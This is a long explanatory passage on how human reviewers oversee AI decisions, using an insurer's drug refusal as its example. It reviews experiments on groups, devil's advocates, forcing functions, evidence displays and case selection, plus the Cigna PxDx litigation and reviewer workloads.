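The groups did have some advantages. When they correctly overrode the AI, they were more confident than individuals who did so. Individuals were also 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants than for White ones, while the gap for groups was under 2 points. The researchers found no significant difference on several other measures of fairness.

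Chiang and colleagues also compared groups whose members had judged practice cases similarly with groups whose members had judged them differently. The more diverse groups followed the AI less but were no more accurate. A panel of people who think differently may therefore defer less to the AI without making better decisions, at least when no member has information that the others lack.

### Appointing someone to disagree

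Groups have long tried to counter conformity by appointing a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which this led groups to re-examine their opinions and make better decisions. But people assigned the role argue less persuasively than people who truly hold the opposing view, and they may worry about losing their colleagues' acceptance, a risk that software doesn't face.

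The researchers therefore had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, join the discussion as devil's advocate. They recruited 350 people online and formed 120 groups, which again predicted reoffending. This time, each person recorded a prediction before seeing the AI's, and the majority decided after the discussion. The devil's advocate challenged the AI's prediction in some groups and the majority's first opinion in others. It either posted a few questions at the start or kept replying throughout.

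Only one of the four versions significantly improved accuracy. Groups with a devil's advocate that kept challenging the AI scored 0.135 standard deviations higher than groups without one, which is perhaps six or seven percentage points. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the devil's advocate had no effect, was 0.047. Since the researchers compared four versions with the same control group, at least one result this strong would occur by chance in nearly one in five such experiments.

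It is also unclear whether the groups got better at catching the AI's errors. None of the four versions significantly changed how often groups followed wrong predictions. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier offences out of the AI's training data, and the AI was right about only 37.5% of those in the experiment. The devil's advocate didn't reliably help with these cases, where a group most needs to disagree.

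Challenging the majority had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model's arguments weren't persuasive enough, or that attacking people's own opinions discouraged them from talking. Members of the most accurate groups rated their teammates' contributions as less precise and less useful than control-group members rated theirs. Some participants ignored the devil's advocate when it repeated itself. An organisation that judged such a tool by how much staff liked it might drop the only version that helped.

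A devil's advocate that sees only the insurer's three sentences can't identify the missing drug, but it could ask how far back the pharmacy claims go, which might prompt someone to check the record. A physician who has found the letter can object without playing devil's advocate, but she needs a chance to speak before her colleagues make up their minds.

The Delphi method, which Gu and colleagues describe, is one way to give her that chance. Members submit their opinions anonymously, someone summarises them for the group, and each member may privately revise her view, sometimes over several rounds. Gu and colleagues suggest that a language model could write the summaries, but did not test this. A summary that reported only the votes, two to uphold and one to override, would omit the decisive fact on page 31.

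### Child-protection teams with a risk score

Grimon and Mills provide much stronger evidence about professionals at work, because they ran a randomised trial on real decisions by the Colorado teams. For 17 months from November 2020, a program randomly assigned each newly reported household to one of two groups, and teams could see risk scores for only one of them. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group. The trial covered 4,681 children, and about 170 social workers took part.

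The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the agency would place a child in foster care within two years. It was based almost entirely on the family's past contact with the agency. The screen didn't explain why a score was high or low, so teams saw only part of the tool's reasoning. But they knew what kind of information the tool used, and they had just heard the new allegation, which the score left out. They could ignore the score, and they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

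The researchers measured the children's later hospital visits, which the agency's decisions don't directly determine. They combined six kinds of visit associated with abuse or neglect, such as injuries and emergencies, into an index of harm.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of harm (standard deviations) | 0 | −0.050 | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (−21%) | 0.068 |
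| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (−60%) | 0.004 |

All six kinds of visit became less frequent, although none of the reductions was individually significant at the 5% level. The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them into an index or the analysis of the worst 1%. Other ways of building the index gave similar results. The trial is therefore good but not overwhelming evidence that the score protected children.

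Teams with the score chose different families to investigate, not more of them, and they seem to have chosen better. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it didn't. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterward if the team had the score, though this difference was only marginally significant.

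The teams achieved this without simply following the score. Families with high scores were no more likely to get a visit than families with low ones, whether or not the team could see the score. One reason is that a long history with the agency doesn't justify an investigation if the new allegation is minor, while a credible report of sexual abuse requires one even if the family has no history.

When the score was available, teams mentioned siblings or custody 4.1 percentage points more often in the meeting notes and used words about timing, such as "new" or "prior", 4.3 points more often. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, including those where the notes recorded uncertainty. Grimon and Mills describe this evidence as suggestive and think the score may have saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed.

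They also estimated what would have happened if the county had ignored the teams and investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, and whatever realistic benefit an investigation was assumed to have, children would have fared no better than they did when teams used the score. The difference could have been due to chance, so the trial doesn't prove that the teams improved on the algorithm.

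The trial provides even less evidence about what a team adds to a single reviewer, because teams made the decisions in both groups. It measures the benefit of giving a team a score. Most teams had four to six members, and the estimated benefits were larger in bigger teams, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Bigger teams reduced disparities between groups of children more on some measures. However, the county didn't assign team sizes at random, and days with six social workers may differ from days with four in workload or in who turned up.

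State law requires teams for these decisions, so the county couldn't have sent some reports to a single social worker for comparison. It could randomly vary team size, which would at least show whether the fifth and sixth members make a difference.

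## What to show reviewers and in what order

Having several physicians review every refusal is expensive. The insurer could instead keep one physician and change what her screen shows or when. Some of the changes researchers have proposed aim to stop her from starting with the model's conclusion or accepting it without much thought, and others aim to help her notice what the rationale leaves out. Most tests of these changes used online participants.

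### Judging before seeing the model's output

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. A physician whose screen opens with "refuse" and a score of 0.83 may read the record looking for confirmation and stop at page 10 because nothing so far contradicts the model. If she has to record her own decision before the recommendation appears, the recommendation can't affect how she reads the record.

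Judging a case first helps a reviewer reach the right answer, but reading the model's reasoning afterwards can still change her mind. In Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment, people decided alone first, yet reading the model's reasoning made them agree with the model more. The experiment had no group that saw the recommendation straight away, so judging first may have helped, but not enough to cancel the effect of a persuasive rationale.

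A first judgement can also mislead the person who made it. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's triage recommendations more when they matched the psychologists' own judgement. If the physician stops at page 10 and writes "refuse", the model's recommendation will look like an independent second opinion, even though neither she nor the model has taken the letter into account.

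The main drawback is time, because the reviewer has to work through each file as if there were no model. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' views on ways to counter anchoring, hints at this objection in its title. But the insurer gets a record of her first judgements, which it needs to tell whether she made the same mistake as the model independently or deferred to it.

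### Forcing a pause

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", design features that interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's advice. People either made their own judgment before seeing the advice, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it to appear.

The 199 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, looked at pictures of meals and had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score. Some faced one of the three forcing functions, and some had no AI.

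| | No AI | AI shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people still did much worse on these meals than those who had no AI. The three versions did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that answering first worked better than simply waiting.

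Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its advice at once and about 67% with a forcing function. With forcing functions, people therefore gained 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and lost about 5 points on the rest, which nearly cancelled the gain. The loss could be due to chance, but if it is real, the same design would lower overall accuracy by 2 to 3 points with an AI that is wrong only 10% of the time.

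Participants found the system more complex with a forcing function. Those who trusted the AI more, or liked the system better, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so staff satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a design works. The forcing functions also helped people more if they enjoy effortful thinking.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In another experiment it cites, people relied less on wrong AI answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw the whole solution. This counts against withholding some of the reasoning to make reviewers think. *Who Does What?* (2026) adds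 that forcing functions made automation bias worse in some studies, and that physicians who see too many warnings stop responding to them, which is known as alert fatigue.

An insurer that imposes a 30-second wait on 1,000 refusals pays for more than eight hours of physicians' time. Thirty seconds is far too short to read forty pages, and the wait doesn't ensure that a physician reads any of them.

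### Showing evidence without a verdict

Another approach is to show reviewers the material the model collected but not its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with people recruited on Prolific, an online research platform. Participants rated whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate, and could search the web themselves.

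An AI assistant had already checked each sentence. It split the sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim, and judged the claims and the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs that failed a format check. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that reached the most common verdict. The researchers divided this output into parts and showed different combinations to nine groups, while a tenth group worked unaided. Each group had about 72 people.

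The main results cover 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. The assistant was right about 60.5% of them, compared with 67.3% for unaided participants. The table shows how each of the nine displays changed people's accuracy compared with working unaided. Two displays with the same results share a row.

| What participants saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
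| Evidence, reasoning, judgements and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgements | Better | Worse |
| Overall judgement and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Overall judgement alone | Better | No significant change |
| Reasoning, confidence or both, but no judgement (two displays) | Better | No significant change |
| Evidence and search results | Better | No significant change |
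| Search results alone | No significant change | No significant change |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Three combinations made people significantly less accurate when the assistant was wrong, and all three included its judgement together with something that supported it. Accuracy fell most when people saw evidence, reasoning and judgements together. They were right on 86% of the sentences that the assistant had judged correctly, but the published averages imply that they were right on only 45% of those it had misjudged, compared with 61.5% for unaided participants.

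The experiment does not show that a bare judgement is safe. The result for judgement with confidence was only just significant (p = 0.042), and one of the displays classed as harmless had almost the same estimated effect. The difference between the full output and the evidence alone is much clearer.

People who saw only evidence and search results correctly judged 79.3% of the sentences that the assistant got right, compared with 71.3% for unaided participants. On the sentences the assistant got wrong, they scored 64.0%, slightly above the 61.5% for unaided participants. Their overall accuracy was 73.3%, significantly better than that of unaided participants. It was also higher than the 69.8% for people who saw the full output without confidence, but that difference could be due to chance.

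Which display leaves fewer errors depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with evidence alone, the full output gains about 7 points when the assistant is right and loses about 19 when it is wrong. If those differences held for other cases, evidence alone would leave fewer errors only if the model were wrong more than about 26% of the time. An insurer whose model is wrong in 10% of cases would have fewer total errors with the full output, but reviewers would miss more of the model's wrongful refusals, which review is supposed to catch.

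The evidence also stopped helping in a later round, by which time unaided participants had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of 1,918 sentences. In that round, the full output with confidence made people significantly less accurate overall. A physician who has reviewed refusals for years may resemble these practised participants more than the new ones. Evidence, reasoning and judgements still misled people when they could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right.

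In the psoriasis case, the model would choose which excerpts to show, probably the line about the diagnosis, the one earlier drug in the claims and the rule that requires two. All three are genuine, and together they imply a refusal almost as clearly as stating it would. The model would leave out the letter on page 31, which it couldn't read. Removing the verdict makes the output less persuasive, but the selected excerpts can omit the same evidence a rationale would.

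### Listing what a sound decision needs

Readers miss most omissions because there is no text to check. A list of required considerations could make omissions easier to notice by giving each consideration a field that stays empty until someone fills it.

The insurer would write the list before anyone sees the model's rationale for a case. Someone who starts from the rationale will tend to list the points that it covers, and then find that it covers them. A physician and a person who knows the insurer's databases could write one list for each coverage rule. For the psoriasis drug, it might include:

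- Is the diagnosis one that the plan covers?
- Which earlier drugs has the patient taken, according to the claims, the notes and the letters?
- How far back do the claims go, and was the patient insured elsewhere before then?
- Which pages of the record could the model not read?
- Did each earlier drug fail, as the plan defines failure?

The physician can answer the first question and part of the second from the rationale. It contains nothing about the third or fourth, so those two fields are empty, which gives the physician a reason to look up the start date of the claims and open page 31.

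The list works in this case only because it includes questions about the evidence as well as the rule. If it contained only the conditions for approval, the physician would complete every field, entering "one earlier drug, two required", and the refusal would stand. Whoever writes the list has to anticipate how the data can be misleading, and will miss problems nobody has seen before. The physician might also copy the model's answers without checking them, so the form should require a page number or a date instead of a tick.

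No published study seems to have tested such a list with people who review AI decisions, but there is indirect evidence that it might help. A language model found far more omissions, with no more false alarms, after it received definitions of the flaws to look for. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which breaking an AI's data analysis into editable subgoals and assumptions made it easier for people to verify and steer. But that breakdown started from the AI's own output, so people could still miss an assumption that the output left unstated.

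Letting reviewers adapt the list, or feed it into the model, might backfire. *If I Had All the Time in the World* describes an experiment by Solomon in which people who believed they had customised a recommendation system followed its advice more, whether or not the advice was accurate.

The cost per case can be small. If the list adds four minutes to a review and a physician's time costs 120 dollars an hour, each case costs 8 dollars more. At 1,500 dollars per error, the list pays for itself if it prevents one additional error in every 187 cases and adds no false overrides. A trial with planted omissions could show whether it does.

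### Saying what is missing

A notice is simpler than a list because the software can write it. For the physician, it might state that the three sentences are a summary, that the model could not read page 31, and that the model used pharmacy claims, starting two years ago, that aren't shown on the screen.

The notice that page 31 was unreadable is far more useful than the notice that the rationale is a summary. Every rationale is a summary, so that second notice would appear on all 1,000 refusals and couldn't help the physician distinguish wrong refusals from correct ones. At most, it would make her more suspicious of every refusal, so she would catch more errors but also override more correct refusals. A notice about an unreadable page appears only on cases that have one, and it shows her where to look.

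Experiments offer little evidence on either kind. In the hiring experiment, people agreed with the model less after Chen and colleagues told them which score it lacked and gave them that score at the same time, so nobody can separate the effect of the notice from that of the information. In a real review, the physician may get only the notice and have to find the missing information.

In the DeepMind study, everyone who had the assistant saw a warning that some claims might be missing and that the summary and evidence could be misleading. The full output still misled them. No group used the assistant without the warning, so we can't tell whether the warning reduced the harm.

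Notices can also help people choose which AI system to use. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) let people decide whether to make a prediction themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. When participants could see each system's accuracy, they avoided the poor ones more often, but they didn't change how often they delegated. With full information about quality, they still delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Choosing a system isn't the same as reviewing its output in a case, but the experiment shows that a notice can improve one decision without changing a related one.

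Software can report only the gaps it can detect. For example, it can record the date the claims begin and count the pages where text recognition failed. But if an earlier refusal in the notes influenced the model and doesn't appear in the chain of thought, the software can't report that influence.

### Showing several models' opinions

A second model might not make the same mistake as the first. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested whether people decide better with advice from one, three or five AI systems. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing platform. Each participant judged 50 cases on one of three questions: whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again.

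Every participant answered first, then read each system's prediction and explanation, and then gave a final answer. The systems were simple decision trees, each right in exactly 70% of cases, and a language model put the main reasons for each prediction into sentences. Before seeing any advice, participants were right in 64% of cases on average.

With three advisers instead of one, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Three advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five were not significantly better than one on any task. Even with three advisers, the typical participant on the dating task scored below the 70% that any one of the systems would have achieved alone.

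Agreement among the advisers had a stronger effect than how many there were. The table shows how often people with three advisers kept a correct first answer when most or all of the advisers were wrong.

| Task | All three advisers wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting system made people much more likely to keep a correct answer. When five systems gave advice, one dissenter also reduced agreement with the majority on the reoffending and dating tasks. But when the five split three to two, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones, and their confidence fell on the income and reoffending tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion from too many conflicting opinions.

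The researchers didn't assign agreement at random, so the unanimous cases may have differed from the others in other ways. Following a unanimous panel can also be sensible. If three systems are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, they are right in about 93% of the cases where they all agree. A person who is right 64% of the time and disagrees with all three should defer to the systems, which would be right in about 88% of such cases.

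The value of multiple opinions depends on that independence. They protect the physician against errors peculiar to one model, but not against a gap in a file that all the models read. Three language models that read the same faint scan would probably all miss the second drug and recommend refusal. Their agreement would falsely reassure her, as would agreement among people who had all read the same account.

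In the DeepMind study, showing two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts also avoided overreliance, but it didn't help people when one side was right. This display had twice as much text as the next longest, and the researchers suspect some participants ignored it. An insurer would have to pay for the additional models as well as the reading time.

### Showing information about fairness

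A reviewer who knows that a model treats one group worse than another might correct for it. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people recruited online, none of them parole experts, to grant or deny parole. Half were Black and half White, with equal numbers of men and women.

The researchers copied the records of real defendants and changed the race or sex in the copies, so that every criminal history appeared equally often in each group. Each participant made 8 decisions unaided, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how strongly the AI was biased for or against an ethnic group and which factors contributed to the bias. The charts were randomly generated, and the recommendations were also simulated and were right exactly half the time.

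The researchers calculated how far each participant's accuracy differed between Black and White candidates, and between men and women, ignoring the direction of the difference.

| | Unaided | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Gap in accuracy by race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap in accuracy by sex (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected by chance (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |
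| Usability score (0–100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but the fourth row, which is not from their paper, suggests another explanation. Someone who judges only four Black and four White candidates will often do better on one group by luck, and the gap due to luck is usually smaller with sixteen of each. For an unbiased person who is 60% accurate, the average gap would shrink from about 27 points to 14 just because there are more questions. In every condition, the observed gap is no larger than the average gap expected from luck alone.

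The researchers report that a simulation run before the study ruled out an effect from the different numbers of questions, but the match with chance is hard to dismiss. The gap between men and women also shrank, although the charts showed only ethnic bias. A new study could settle the matter by giving people equal numbers of decisions in each condition.

According to the paper, participants' denials were also more often right with the chart. On average, 63% of a person's denials were right with it, compared with 45% without help. But more than half of all unaided denials must have been right, because half of the candidates had reoffended and about 60% of all decisions were right. The 45% average is probably low because it gives equal weight to people who denied parole only a few times.

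The chart did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI (58.9% without it and 56.6% with it), but it made the system harder to use. Participants identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, so many of them misread the information meant to guide them.

A fairness display describes a model's record across many people, but the physician is deciding about one patient. A chart showing that the insurer's model wrongly refuses older patients more often might lead her to check their files more carefully. It might also lead her to approve more of their requests without checking, which would change the balance of approvals between age groups without making her better at finding wrong refusals. In the biography experiment, people overrode the system more often when explanations highlighted gender-related words, but they were no more accurate.

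### A possible order for the psoriasis refusal

These designs can be combined because they apply at different points in the review. The physician could start with the record, the pharmacy claims and the list of required considerations, along with notices about the unreadable page and the date the claims begin. She would then fill in the list and write down a provisional decision before seeing the model's recommendation.

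If the two agree, the case can close without her reading the rationale. If they disagree, she needs to know what the model relied on, so the screen could show the excerpts behind its recommendation before any argument for it. She would see that the excerpts include only one source on earlier drugs and omit her letter.

This order puts persuasive material last, after the reviewer has written down her own reasons. It also makes the model less useful as a shortcut. When the model correctly refuses, she may spend twenty minutes reaching the conclusion it reached at once. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence, and we can't predict its effect by adding up results for the parts. In the DeepMind study, the same evidence was harmless when shown alone but part of a misleading package when shown with a judgement.

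| Design | Failure it addresses | Tested on professionals? | Tested on online participants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Anchoring on the model's answer | In part: psychologists accepted matching advice more readily | Yes: reasoning still raised agreement afterwards |
| Forced pause | Accepting advice without thinking | Unclear: no benefit in psychiatric risk decisions, by participants of unstated profession | Yes: less overreliance, no gain in total accuracy |
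| Evidence without a verdict | Persuasion by the model's judgement and reasoning | No known test | Yes: helped at first, not after practice |
| List of required considerations | Omissions that nobody notices | No known test | No known test |
| Notice of what is missing | Treating a summary or a partial file as complete | No known test | Only together with other changes |
| Several models' opinions | Errors peculiar to one model | No known test | Yes: three beat one on two of three tasks |
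| Fairness information | Unequal treatment of groups | No known test | Yes: smaller gaps, which chance could explain |

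## Choosing cases for full review and testing the reviewers

Suppose the insurer's model recommends 500 refusals a day, and one physician has 420 minutes to review them. If she looks at every refusal, she has about 50 seconds for each, or little more than a second per page of a forty-page record. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, she can complete 35 a day, or 7% of them. A better screen might save her a minute or two per check, but she would still have to leave most of the refusals unchecked or skim them all.

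### 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known figures on skimming come from ProPublica, an investigative news organisation. It reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of accepted tests and procedures. According to former employees, doctors then denied the mismatched claims in batches without opening the patients' files.

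Doing 300,000 reviews takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and would take 60,000 hours at 12 minutes each, or about two months of full-time work for 200 physicians. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of these claims were worth. Cigna had previously paid such claims without review, which is another way to deal with limited reviewer capacity.

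Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said PxDx did not let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews took place after patients had received care, so they decided only who paid. In its answer to a class action, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx is much simpler than a language model that writes a rationale.

A federal judge in California let part of that class action go ahead in March 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so by using PxDx. The judge rejected a reading that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He ruled only that the claim was plausible, not that Cigna had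 broken the law. Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million people. The trial is scheduled for 30 November 2027, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists new laws in seven states, most of which forbid insurers to deny care based on AI output alone. Washington's law, in force since June 2026, requires the human reviewer to consider the provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers there must also report the percentage of their prior authorization denials that were aided by AI, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Neither summary mentions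 a minimum time per case. A physician who has 50 seconds for a case could hardly consider everything Washington requires, and the reported percentage would not show that the review was so short.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in experiments where people search images for a target. It can occur even if the reviewer remains just as skilled and careful. In the signal detection model described earlier, she overrides the AI's decision when her suspicion passes a threshold. If she knows that the AI is almost always right, she has good reason to raise that threshold, because a larger share of her suspicions will be false alarms.

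The effect can be large. The physician in the earlier calculation catches 40% of wrong refusals and overrides 5% of correct ones when the model errs in 10% of cases. In the signal detection model, she gets these rates by overriding whenever she thinks a refusal is at least 29% likely to be wrong. If the insurer buys a model that errs in 1% of cases and she still uses the 29% cutoff, she catches only about 2% of wrong refusals. Her ability to tell right refusals from wrong ones (d′) is 1.39 in both cases. Real reviewers' detection rates may fall less than this, since few reviewers know the error rate or adjust to it perfectly.

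Because errors are rare, she also gets little practice at spotting them. If 1% of refusals are wrong, a random sample of 35 a day would contain an error about once every three days. Even if she caught 40% of them, that would be one about every seven working days, and she would rarely learn about those she missed.

A long run of good advice can make people less alert. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments, in which people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers and were then worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece and gives no rates.

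An insurer can counter the effect by sending its physician a queue in which errors are more common, or by adding errors of its own.

### Which 35 refusals to check

Suppose 50 of the 500 refusals are wrong. If the insurer picks 35 at random, they will contain 3.5 errors on average, of which the physician catches 1.4, or 2.8% of the total. If the insurer can instead use a selection rule to pick 35 refusals that contain 30% of all errors, she sees 15 errors and catches 6, or 12% of the total.

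Selecting cases also reduces the number of correct refusals the reviewer wrongly overrides. Only 20 of the 35 selected refusals are correct, and she wrongly overrides one of them while correcting six errors, which leaves five fewer errors overall. With 35 random refusals, she would wrongly override 1.6 on average, slightly more than she would correct. To catch six errors by skimming all 500 refusals, she would need to detect 12% of the errors while spending 50 seconds on each case. She would also have to override fewer than six of the 450 correct refusals for the total number of errors to fall.

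The obvious way to select is by the model's confidence, with the lowest scores going to the physician first. This works only if wrong outputs tend to have lower scores than right ones. Selection by stakes gives priority to cases where an error would do the most harm. The two belong together, because the expected benefit of checking a refusal is

p·d·W − (1 − p)·f·A,

where p is now the chance that this particular refusal is wrong, and W and A are again the harms from a wrongful refusal and a wrongful approval. Suppose a refused cancer drug has a 4% chance of being a mistake and W is 100, while a refused skin cream has a 30% chance and W is 5. With d at 40%, the first term is 1.6 for the cancer drug and 0.6 for the cream. Confidence alone would put the cream first. If some checks take much longer than others, the insurer should compare the benefit per minute.

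A third possibility is to run several models, or one model with several sets of instructions, and review the cases where their outputs differ. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) tested selection by confidence and by disagreement on a public-service task, sorting 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics. Yorke used OpenAI's older GPT-4o model in eight set-ups, which differed in features such as the examples in the prompt and whether the model reasoned before answering. Depending on the set-up, 68.2% to 70.3% of the labels matched those of human coders.

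Yorke then applied one rule to all eight set-ups, sending an output to a human if its score was below 0.99. This rule flagged 0.9% of outputs in one set-up and 41.0% in another. At those rates, an insurer with 500 refusals a day would send four or five cases or 205 cases to a physician who can check 35. Sending the 35 lowest-scoring cases each day instead would keep the workload steady, but it would not make the scores more informative.

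The next table shows how well the rules found errors. Its last column is calculated from Yorke's published rates and counts any label that differs from the human coders' as an error.

| Rule | Share of outputs sent to review | Share of errors they contain |
|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.99, default set-up | 36.0% | about 65% |
| Score below 0.99, chain of thought first | 0.9% | about 1.5% |
| Any disagreement among the eight set-ups | 24.3% | about 48% |

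With a chain of thought, almost every score was close to one, whether or not the label matched. This may be partly because the software could read the score at a point in the text before the final answer. An organisation that turns on reasoning to improve its model could therefore accidentally stop most of its human review.

The default set-up did concentrate errors, but less than in the example, where 7% of cases contain 30% of the errors. With about 30% of the labels wrong, no selection of 7% could contain more than 23% of the errors. Yorke's routing was also hypothetical, as nobody reviewed the flagged questions. Some of the "errors" are also defensible. For example, three set-ups classified a question about a women's refuge in financial crisis as social welfare, while the human coders chose law and crime.

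### Random checks for confident errors

On 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. These questions make up slightly more than half of the default set-up's errors, and none would reach a reviewer under a rule that selects cases where the set-ups disagree.

The psoriasis refusal could be missed in the same way, and its score of 0.83 might also be too high to put it on the list of doubtful cases. If the physician checks only doubtful cases, the insurer can't learn how often the model is wrong when it appears confident, or notice when that rate changes.

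The insurer could reserve five of her 35 daily checks for refusals picked at random from those not otherwise selected. This would reduce the number of errors she catches by less than one a day. Each unselected refusal has only about a 1% chance of being picked, so the random checks are unlikely to help any particular patient, but they add up to 100 in 20 working days. If 3% of the unselected refusals share an undiscovered fault, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them is among the 100. The chance that she catches at least one is 70%, because she misses 60% of the errors she sees.

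The insurer must also report the model's accuracy on the random cases separately, because the choice of cases can change the measured accuracy. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the default set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed.

### Choosing who reviews

*Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) tested whether the review job should go to whoever is best at making the decision alone, using language models as reviewers instead of people. Two models had each answered 803 of the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. Both then reviewed the answers of a third model, which had 786 right.

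| | Haiku-4-5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right when working alone | 803 | 803 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 98 of 214 | 93 of 214 |
| Right answers spoiled | 122 of 786 | 66 of 786 |
| Right after review | 762 | 813 |

Both reviewers had a detection rate of about 45%, but Haiku-4-5's false override rate was 15.5%, almost twice GPT-5.4-mini's 8.4%. By the earlier formula, GPT-5.4-mini reduces errors whenever the original is wrong more than 16% of the time, while Haiku-4-5 does so only above 25%. The third model was wrong 21% of the time, so review by GPT-5.4-mini reduced errors and review by Haiku-4-5 increased them.

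Over four such comparisons, choosing the reviewer by results on the review task instead of by solo score made final answers 2.9 percentage points more accurate. In a second experiment, on small numerical reports, it made no difference. Human reviewers may differ from one another in other ways, but an insurer could run the same test on its physicians by having them review prepared refusals as well as decide cases from scratch.

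Bui and Mai also found that the cases where two reviewers disagree are enough to show which reviewer is better, but not whether either is good. They compared two methods of producing 48 reports on electricity demand. The methods gave different figures in only five reports, and both figures were wrong in all five, so the methods tied. Bui and Mai had to recompute the 43 matching figures to learn that 35 of those were wrong too.

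### Escalation and stopping the system

Some cases need more time, evidence or authority than the physician has. "Escalate if unsure" is a weak rule, because she has to decide during a busy day whether her doubt deserves a colleague's time. The insurer could name the triggers and the recipients instead:

| Trigger | Who receives the case |
|---|---|
| An unreadable page or a missing document could change the result | The dermatologist's office, with the refusal on hold |
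| Two physicians disagree about the evidence | A third physician |
| Two physicians read the coverage rule differently | The person responsible for the rule |
| A wrongful refusal could do serious harm within days | A senior physician, the same day |
| The same fault turns up in several cases | Someone who can suspend the model |

The power to escalate a case does little good if reviewers are penalized for using it. A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that someone who may reject an output but must clear several hundred by the end of the day is in a very different position from someone with the time and support to disagree. Internal documents in a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth showed that its subsidiary naviHealth set staff a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm had projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, according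 to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

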